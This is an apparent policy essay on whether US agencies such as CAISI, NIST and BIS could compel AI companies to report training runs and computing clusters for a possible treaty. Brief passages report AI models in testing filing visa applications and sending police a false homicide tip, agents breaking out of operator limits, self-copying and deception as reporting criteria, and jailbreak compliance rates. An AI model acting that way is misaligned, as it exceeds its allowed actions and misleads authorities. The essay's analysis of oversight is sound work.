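# The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Federal Power to Compel AI Reporting

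## What a treaty declaration is and where an agency's power to demand one comes from

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the office in the US Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models for the federal government. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it has no power of its own to make them report anything. An international agreement on AI might require more than voluntary cooperation can guarantee. Proposals for such agreements include a duty to declare large computing clusters and large training runs (the computations, often lasting months, that produce a new model). Private companies hold most of this information. If the United States accepted the duty, who in the federal government could make companies provide it?

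A treaty declaration is a report that a treaty obliges a state to make about activities or facilities on its territory. Governments usually compile it from company reports, as the United States does for chemical plants and civil nuclear sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a possible version for AI. Organisations that own or use AI hardware on a large scale, such as AI developers and cloud providers, would report confidentially on the clusters they own and what they run there. Verifiers would then check that the declared uses comply with the agreement and that no large cluster or use is missing. The paper treats ownership as less sensitive than use. That seems right, since a very large data centre is hard to hide, while companies closely guard the details of how they trained their next models.

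*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets goals for verifiers: locate AI hardware, confirm that known hardware is not running a large training run, and confirm that model evaluation results are authentic. The paper uses limits on the computing power used in pre-training, the first stage of training, as a proxy for danger, because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to write better limits. It covers international rules, not domestic regulation, so it does not settle who would compel an American company to report.

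### No treaty in force requires AI declarations

As of December 2026, no treaty in force requires a state to declare AI training runs or computing clusters. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified. To take effect, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union in May. At least three months must also pass after the fifth ratification, so the convention could not take effect before February 2027.

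Even if the Council of Europe's AI treaty entered into force, it would not require private companies to report which AI systems they are running. The "declaration" in Article 3 is a state's explanation of how it will address risks from those companies.

Two declarations signed in November 2026 did not fill the gap either. On 9 November, nine heads of state and government and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration, a diplomatic statement. According to the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), it commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and commits the signatories more generally to share information about serious incidents. It contains no duty to declare training runs or clusters, and the United States did not sign it. A few days later, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration,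 which concerns supply chains for "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), it covers the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and the protection of ports, energy and computer networks.

Washington and Beijing have even less in writing. In September the two governments discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but VOA reported in mid-November that it was not yet operational. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The same article quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". Lawyers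 can prepare for the possibility of a treaty with AI declarations, but the present administration shows no sign of seeking one.

### From the treaty to the company

A treaty of this kind places its duty on the country that joins it. In American law, the duty reaches a private company only if the treaty is self-executing, which means that courts can apply it directly, or if Congress passes implementing legislation, a statute that extends the duty to persons and companies. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), after President George W. Bush tried to make the Texas courts follow a judgment of the International Court of Justice. The Court held that a president cannot turn a non-self-executing treaty duty into domestic law on his own. A treaty on AI declarations would almost certainly need a statute to set the forms, the deadlines and the penalties for a false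 report, because treaties normally leave these details to each country.

Suppose a treaty required every party to declare, once a year, each cluster above a certain size. Congress would pass the implementing legislation. The President, or Congress in the statute itself, would designate a national authority, the government body that deals with the treaty organisation and oversees compliance at home. That authority, or another agency working with it, would issue a regulation telling companies what to file and when. The authority would check the companies' reports for gaps, combine them into a national declaration and send it to the treaty organisation. The organisation might then send questions back through the authority to the companies, perhaps with a request to visit a site.

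A declaration can go to another country instead of an international organisation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out multilateral nuclear verification, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly. This difference would matter little to an American company at the reporting stage, because it would still file with the US government.

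A country can sometimes implement a treaty through existing law instead of passing new legislation. When the European Union ratified the Council of Europe convention, it declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies through its AI Act, which it had adopted in 2024. The United States has no comparable federal statute on AI. Without one, or an older law that applies, a company could legally refuse to report, and the United States would breach a treaty in which it had promised a complete declaration.

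### Kinds of legal authority

Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how agencies work, an agency may not require a report or make an inspection "except as authorized by law" (5 U.S.C. § 555(c)). Anyone who proposes that an agency collect AI declarations must therefore identify a law that authorizes it to do so.

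The statute may give the power directly to an agency, or to the President, who then delegates it. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law on industry and national defense, gives the President the power to require information from companies. The President delegated that power to the Commerce Department, among others, and within Commerce the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it. Because delegation cannot enlarge the power, BIS can require only what Congress authorized the President to require.

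An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch, often used to delegate. Officials have to follow a lawful order, but a company doesn't have to file a report because of one unless the order rests on a law that applies to the company. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the seizure. It held that the President's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power.

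*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) gives some support to the argument that a treaty declaration belongs to foreign affairs, where the President has more room to act. In that case, the Court upheld the orders that carried out the agreement ending the Iran hostage crisis. But it relied on an emergency powers statute for some of those orders, and for the rest on a long history of Congress accepting Presidents' settlements of claims. Compulsory reports on private computing have no such history, and *Medellín* makes it harder still to base the duty on a treaty alone. President Biden's lawyers evidently saw the problem, because Executive Order 14110, his 2023 order on AI, based its reporting demands on the DPA.

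Where a statute allows it, an agency can write detailed duties into a regulation. It normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, responds to the significant ones and issues a final rule. Only the final rule is binding, and it applies to everyone who falls within its terms. A court can strike it down if it goes beyond the statute, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. A rule that stretches an old statute to cover AI is therefore more likely to be struck down.

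A subpoena is a narrower tool. It orders a named recipient to produce documents or give testimony, usually for a particular investigation. The agency also needs statutory authority to issue one, and if the recipient refuses to comply, the agency generally has to ask a court to enforce it. Courts apply a lenient test. Under *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. But the agency must already know what to ask for, and a company that receives no subpoena has no duty to come forward.

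A contract is different because the company agrees to the duty. The government can ask for reports in return for money, access or technical help. It can hold a company that signs to any enforceable terms, but it has no claim under the contract on a company that doesn't sign.

### NIST, CAISI and BIS

Three Commerce Department offices that often come up in American AI policy have very different powers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement and standards agency without general regulatory powers. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017, updated September 2026) describes its AI work as research, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and the application of best practices.

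NIST asks for public comment, much as an agency does on a proposed rule. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that a model gives its users. The finished document will still be guidance, so a company that ignores it will not have broken a federal regulation.

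CAISI is part of NIST and has no more power to compel than NIST does. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. It had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to put it into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By November the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its May agreements and the House bill predate the change.

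AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that, according to two former officials, the office had recently been asked to report informally to part of the White House. This may change who sees its findings first, but not what it can demand from a company, because the White House cannot give it a power that Congress never granted.

BIS is the regulator among the three. It runs the export control system, issuing binding rules, deciding on licences and penalising violations. It also sends out industrial base surveys, which are mandatory questionnaires under section 705 about an industry's capacity to support national defense. The Commerce Department used the kind of power that BIS has and NIST lacks when it tightened China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November 2026, a step mentioned in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent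 says*.

In principle, BIS could make the demand and CAISI's specialists could read the answers. But the demand would have to fit whichever statute BIS relied on, and Congress wrote those statutes for export control and the defense industry, without an AI treaty in mind.

### Five requirements for a reporting power

Federal law provides many ways to get some information from some companies. To collect treaty declarations, an agency needs a power that meets all of the following requirements. If the power fails any one of them, the United States could not reliably keep its treaty promise.

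1. The power must reach all relevant companies. That includes cloud providers and other owners of clusters as well as AI developers, and above all it includes companies that would rather not take part. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration, while Google, Meta and xAI did not. A national declaration with gaps of that size would be of little use to the other parties.

2. It must require regular reports. Companies expand clusters and start new training runs all the time, so a single survey soon goes out of date. The duty has to recur on a schedule, or arise whenever a company crosses a threshold, without a fresh decision by the agency each time. The Paperwork Reduction Act adds a chore here: an agency that puts the same questions to ten or more persons needs approval from the White House budget office, for at most three years at a time. Agencies renew such approvals routinely.

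3. It must allow the government to check the reports. A company can misstate the use of a cluster or leave the cluster out, and a form will not reveal either. Checking takes access to records and sometimes to buildings. If the owner objects to an inspection, the government generally needs a warrant, as the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), and some statute has to authorise the inspection in the first place.

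4. It must allow the information to pass to a treaty body. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose confidential business information unless the law authorises the disclosure, and the statutes under which agencies collect such information often add limits of their own. An agency might therefore obtain a complete report on a training run and still have no right to send it abroad.

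5. It must last as long as the treaty. A treaty may run for decades. A new President can revoke an executive order on the first day in office, a company can let an agreement lapse, and most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. The other parties to the treaty would have good reason to ask what happens to the declarations when one of these runs out.

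## CAISI and the case for voluntary agreements

The largest American AI developers already let CAISI test their models, although no law makes them. If a treaty required AI declarations, the United States could try to get them through voluntary agreements too. Companies would agree to report their clusters and training runs to CAISI, and Congress would not need to pass a statute.

Voluntary agreements would be the quickest way to start collecting declarations, and they fit the Trump administration's policy better than compulsion would. There is also some evidence that they work, since CAISI has used them to test unreleased models and versions of models that lack their usual safeguards. No US agency is known to have obtained that kind of access through a legal order.

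### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it directed NIST to write guidelines and testing methods for advanced AI. Two days later his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, a new office within NIST that would do much of this work. When President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the institute lost part of its purpose, but it remained in the Commerce Department because the order did not mention it.

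In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute and gave it different tasks. In his announcement, as quoted by CIO Dive, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the new tasks. The old mandate is harder to define because it came from several announcements, but Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes it as understanding and defining AI's risks and offering guidance on reducing them.

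| | AI Safety Institute (2023–2025) | CAISI (from June 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Study the risks of AI and advise on reducing them | Evaluate what AI systems can do and find their vulnerabilities, with more attention to commercial potential |
| Risks covered | AI risks in general, including the problem of identifying AI-generated content | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
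| Adversaries' AI | Not a separate task | Assess foreign systems, including hidden flaws and foreign influence through them |
| Role towards industry | Testing and research agreements with developers | Industry's main contact in the government, with voluntary agreements |
| Role abroad | Chair of an international network of safety institutes | Guard against foreign rules that burden American companies |
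| Power to require reports | None | None |

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing at the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The office later kept its testing agreements and added more, which supports MacKenzie's view on testing. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes the phrase about demonstrable risks, which names three fields that were already central to the institute's tests.

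CAISI's role abroad did change, which matters more for a treaty than its new name. It has orders to resist foreign rules on American AI companies, so it would be an odd choice to collect those companies' declarations for an international body. A later secretary could rewrite the orders by issuing a statement, as Lutnick did, but because they are so easy to change, other countries could not count on the next mandate lasting any longer.

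### What the NIST statutes allow

CAISI has no statute of its own, so it relies on the general laws for NIST and on the commerce secretary's control over the department. NIST told its advisory committee in June 2025 that CAISI would stay within NIST and work with other Commerce bureaus (NIST, 2025).

The NIST Act lets NIST carry out research, develop measurement methods, help industry with technology and sign cooperative research agreements (15 U.S.C. § 272). In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress added a section on AI that directs NIST to support technical standards for trustworthy AI and to develop an expressly voluntary framework for managing AI risks (15 U.S.C. § 278h-1). The section also lets NIST set up testbeds, controlled environments for trying out AI systems. These provisions give CAISI a sound basis for testing a model that a company hands over,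 but they do not let it demand the model, require a report on how the company trained it, enter a data centre or fine anyone.

Congress has barred agencies from using information that a company shares for NIST's work on voluntary cybersecurity standards to regulate that company or any other (15 U.S.C. § 272(e)). This limit does not cover CAISI's model tests as a whole, but it helps explain why companies are used to talking frankly with NIST and why they might be less frank if its staff began to enforce reporting duties.

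Congress can give NIST stronger powers, as it did in 2002 when it passed the National Construction Safety Team Act after the collapse of the World Trade Center. The law lets NIST's investigators enter the site of a serious building failure and subpoena evidence, but there is no equivalent for AI.

Federal laboratories and companies often work together under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which may involve sharing staff, equipment and data. CAISI has signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit, according to NIST. The CRADA statute bars the laboratory from disclosing the partner's trade secrets and confidential commercial information (15 U.S.C. § 3710a(c)(7)). A developer would want this protection before sharing an unreleased model. But if CAISI collected treaty declarations under a CRADA, it could not send the confidential parts abroad without the company's consent.

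### The testing agreements

The AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

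The best public description of the agreements is NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements let CAISI evaluate a model before the company releases it, assess it again afterwards and carry out other research. Specialists from other parts of the government may join in, giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

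Developers "frequently" give testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, though that wording doesn't specify how often developers have declined. A released model normally refuses to help with, say, a chemical weapon. A refusal shows that the safeguard worked that time, but not how much the model could help someone who got around it. Testers can measure that ability directly with a version that lacks the safeguard.

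The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Some questions about weapons or cyber operations can't appear in an ordinary test because the correct answers are secret. In a classified facility, cleared staff can ask those questions and compare the model's answers with what the government knows. In his 2025 statement, Lutnick asked CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations, so the agreements go beyond its original task.

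NIST has published a summary of the agreements, but not the agreements themselves. The summary does not give:

- how long before release CAISI receives a model, and whether it receives every major model or only those that the company selects
- how long CAISI may keep a model and the results of its tests
- whether the company can prevent CAISI from publishing those results
- whether a company may withdraw, and how much notice it would have to give.

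The missing text matters less for withdrawal than it might seem, because even if an agreement bound a company for a fixed period, no statute would require the company to renew it. Commerce could presumably also withdraw, or ask for new terms as it did with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What cooperation can obtain

An agency can easily take more than a year to issue a binding reporting rule, and developers may release several new models in that time. CAISI announced agreements with three developers in one day. NIST's release describes the agreements as flexible enough to keep up with rapid progress in AI, and CAISI can change a test without changing a regulation.

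Outside testers may also discover an ability or weakness that a company has overlooked and so could not report. In late 2024, the US and UK institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. In the US institute's tests, o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35 per cent for the best of the other models tested. On a mandatory form, the government could have asked OpenAI for its own results on such a test, but government staff would not have run the test themselves.

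By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST. NIST has not published most of the results, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the evaluations were. Still, that is a respectable record for a small office with no power to compel companies.

Trust between specialists probably helps explain why developers cooperate with CAISI voluntarily. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says CAISI's technical staff are widely regarded as among the best in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. A developer can give people like this a model without safeguards and expect useful criticism in return. If it received a legal demand instead, its lawyers would probably write the reply and answer only what was asked. OpenAI seems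 to value the arrangement, since by August 2026 it had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

CAISI's best-known published evaluation did not depend on an agreement. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. DeepSeek had published its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so CAISI could run the models on its own servers. CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

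The evaluation suited an administration that wants American AI to prevail, which is a reason to read its wider conclusions with some care. But DeepSeek's weights are public, so other researchers could repeat much of the work. Outsiders can't do that with an unreleased American model and have to trust both CAISI and the company. CAISI evaluated a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026.

Cooperation has also produced new tests. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes its 600 expert-written chemistry questions, whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered roughly 67 per cent correctly. Models usually answered even when they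 identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

Companies may refuse to sign voluntary agreements, but supporters of these agreements could respond that the government can use its buying power to persuade companies to sign. CAISI already has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, to support AI evaluation during procurement. The government could go further and require declarations from companies that sell AI to federal agencies. Most large developers would probably accept, but a company that owned a large cluster and sold nothing to the government would have no reason to.

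### CAISI's troubles in 2026

CAISI made three new agreements that year but also had several setbacks. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to that company was part of the reason. In May, the Commerce Department took down the section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. Transformer also reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

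Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the office still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The halt does not seem to have been complete, since NIST lists a CAISI item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on 14 August, and CAISI has continued to publish guidance. Perhaps the restriction mainly affected reports on American models, but the administration has not explained it.

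None of this shows that developers stopped cooperating, and two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that it was continuing its tests and research. A defender of voluntary agreements can fairly say that the White House disrupted the office's leadership and publications but not its access to models. A treaty, however, would also require CAISI to share its reports outside the office. If the White House can stop CAISI from publishing an assessment, it can also stop CAISI from sending a declaration.

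OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in mid-2026 is the best example of a company holding back a model because the government asked. The administration later approved a wider release. The public record shows no statute that required OpenAI to wait, so a request can work, and quickly. But the government had also used export control law against Anthropic's models in June, which gave OpenAI good reason to consider what might follow a refusal. The episode is also weak evidence of CAISI's influence. Transformer found that the office was only marginally involved in the decisions about GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's models, while officials close to the President competed to shape the Anthropic decision.

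The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much funding as CAISI and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer. It puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The Associated Press counts only the yearly $10 million and puts it at about one-eighth of the UK budget. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from CAISI, although CAISI may have reported some in private. The UK institute has no regulatory powers either, which suggests that voluntary testing can achieve a lot with money and good connections, but these would not help CAISI with a company that refused to take part.

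The White House has also become more involved with CAISI. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of CAISI's senior officials would move there to work under Michael Kratsios, who directs science policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited the two men about six months earlier to help manage the office. Some critics, the Associated Press reports, fear that political staff will soften findings that the industry dislikes. Others expect the office to gain attention and perhaps funding. Either could happen. Developers might become more willing to help an office close to the President, or less willing to show it their weaknesses.

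### The voluntary framework of Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order to create a second system of voluntary testing, alongside CAISI's agreements, for models with advanced cyber abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to design a framework with developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

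The National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models are covered. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, in charge of designing the framework. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only one of the bodies they must consult. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from the lobbying firm BGR, reports that an earlier draft from May left Commerce out of the consultation and allowed the government up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days.

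Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. A reporting duty is different because a company can file a report and carry on without waiting for approval, so the clause doesn't rule out compulsory reporting under some other law. But the order contains no reporting duty and cites no statute that could support one, so an agency can't rely on the order to create one.

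The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was ready. It did not release the document, the testing methods or a starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). It still had not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Secrecy makes some sense for the cyber tests, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass or fail. It would not work for a declaration, because a company has to know the threshold to tell whether it must report, and the other parties to a treaty have to know it to notice that a report is missing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order has the NSA both set the standard and decide whether a model meets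 it. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards independently, and that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Both changes would make the framework easier to trust, but they would not oblige developers to use it.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump then asked companies for a broader promise. On 29 September 2026, he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems do what their designers intended. They also promised to work to prevent their tools from hacking into other systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*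 (2026) reported that the accord is legally unenforceable and that Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord and CAISI's testing agreements cover slightly different companies. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among the five developers whose testing agreements NIST has announced. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord. Government officials could ask Meta and Nvidia to agree to testing and Microsoft to sign the accord, but each company could refuse. It is also unclear who would check that the signatories keep their promises. In November, the Associated Press reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor them. In the same article, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role would remain for government testing if companies hire their own evaluators.

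A few days after the accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. It reports directly to him and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. The other leaders, none of whom is a CAISI official, are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief.

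Within a week, the new group had to deal with a report. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form during testing, one in May and the rest in August. Another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The State Department said that it had processed none of the applications and that no one had breached its systems.

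The Force responded with a demand that sounded like a legal duty. In a statement to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, its leaders demanded that all AI companies disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote. The statement referred to national security and to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, presumably the accord, but it named no statute or penalty and did not explain how the Force would enforce the demand.

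A statement from the President's advisers cannot create a legal duty to report. A company that concealed an incident would not break any general duty to report AI incidents to the Force, though it might break another law, for example by lying to federal investigators or ignoring a reporting duty that already applied to it. The Force's members can still pressure a company in other ways, including through federal contracts and Ferguson's agency, which has its own investigative powers. Most developers would probably hesitate to ignore them.

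The White House had said that reporting was "not optional", but guidance from the agencies that would receive the reports soon treated much of it as voluntary. On 16 October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for dealing with AI agents that break out of the limits their operators set during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes all ten as voluntary. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask companies to obey any reporting law that already applies to them, and otherwise to share information on incidents and near misses voluntarily with CAISI and the NSA.

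Anthropic's conduct gives the voluntary approach some support. The company came forward without a subpoena even though it was on poor terms with the administration. But it had discovered the incidents in late September and chose when to report them. A treaty with a reporting deadline could not let each company decide when to report.

### Could an agreement produce a treaty declaration?

An agreement could deal with the Trade Secrets Act better than many statutes could, because a company that signs can consent in advance to its information being shared with a treaty organisation. The company could also promise to report every three months, or whenever it starts a training run above a certain size, so reporting could be regular even under a voluntary system.

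Checking the proposed declarations would be harder, because CAISI's present agreements cover models, while the declarations mainly cover clusters and training runs. Testing a finished model can show that it is good at finding software flaws, but not where the company trained it, whether another model is in training, or whether the company has left a data centre off its list. CAISI is best placed to help with one of the goals that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets for verifiers, which is confirming that model evaluation results are authentic. Checking the hardware would require a company to open its sites and records by agreement, and it could refuse when an inspector most wanted to see them.

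The five developers with testing agreements account for a large share of advanced American AI, but all five signed as developers. A declaration would also need data from companies that own large clusters and mostly rent them out, and from any new developer that grew quickly. Some of these companies would sign, but those with something to hide would be the least likely to. The government could not tell from the agreements how many companies were missing.

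The other problem would be how long the agreements last. Since 2023, the office has had three names and two mandates, renegotiated its oldest agreements, and lost two directors in 2026. To its credit, it has adapted and kept testing. But a treaty partner would want assurance that an American company will still have to report in ten years, and no agreement CAISI has announced could guarantee that.

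## The reporting demands of Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposed rule

In Executive Order 14110, President Biden told the Commerce Department to make AI companies report on their training runs and computing clusters, whether or not they had agreed to any testing. The department sent one compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting rule that September, but the rule never took effect. The proposal is probably still the most detailed plan a US agency has published for collecting AI declarations, and it covers training runs and clusters, the two things a treaty would be most likely to cover.

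### What section 4.2 demanded

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start using the Defense Production Act to require reports on AI models and computing clusters.

A company had to submit a model report if it was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed that it intended to. The order defined this as a model that learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in many contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model also counted if someone could easily modify it to perform well at such tasks, and it counted even if it had safeguards against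 misuse by customers.

Each of these companies had to keep the government informed about:

- its current and planned training, including how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and what security they had against theft
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

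The order required companies to report test results but not to run tests, so a company that had never tested whether its model could copy itself would have had nothing to report about it. The order also directed NIST to write guidance on red-teaming. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report any findings on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

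The duty to report clusters applied more broadly, to any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster, including an owner that trained no models and rented the machines to others. The owner had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. This is arguably the more useful half of section 4.2 for a treaty, because an inspector can't visit a cluster without knowing where it is.

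Words like "dual-use" and "large" do not tell a company exactly when to file. The order therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical thresholds, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until then, these interim thresholds applied:

- for most models, more than 10^26 operations in training, where an operation is one basic calculation such as an addition or a multiplication
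- for models that learn mainly from biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations
- for clusters, a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, with all the machines in a single data centre and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connecting them.

None of these numbers measures danger directly, and a model just under a threshold could be more dangerous than one above it. But a company knows roughly how much computing power a training run will need before the run starts, when there is no model to test. If the government wants reports on planned runs, it has few other numbers it could use.

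Section 4.2 also covered foreign customers of American cloud companies, using a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reports would identify the customer, and foreign resellers would have to supply the same details. Commerce proposed such a rule in January 2024. The rule left out American customers, so its reports could have supplied only part of the information for a national declaration.

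### The survey of January 2024

The 90-day deadline was 28 January 2024. Two days earlier, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Federal Register notice in which BIS later proposed its rule.

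The administration described the reporting requirement in broader terms. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), dated 29 January, said that developers of the most powerful systems "now must share" vital information, especially safety test results, and must also report large clusters. In a news report reproduced by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the survey required companies to tell her department about each new large language model they trained and to share the safety results.

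A single questionnaire can cover a company's plans, but it does not require the company to report an unplanned run that it starts a year later. BIS also had to know about a company before it could send the survey. If it sent the survey only to developers, as the notice suggests, a company that owned a huge cluster but trained no models may never have received one. The order itself could not solve these problems, because it directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports but did not give companies a form or procedure for submitting them.

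Outsiders took some time to work out what Commerce had done. In September 2024, the law firm Mayer Brown wrote on Mondaq only that the White House's January announcement now appeared to refer to the survey. By then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was calling the survey a "pilot" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

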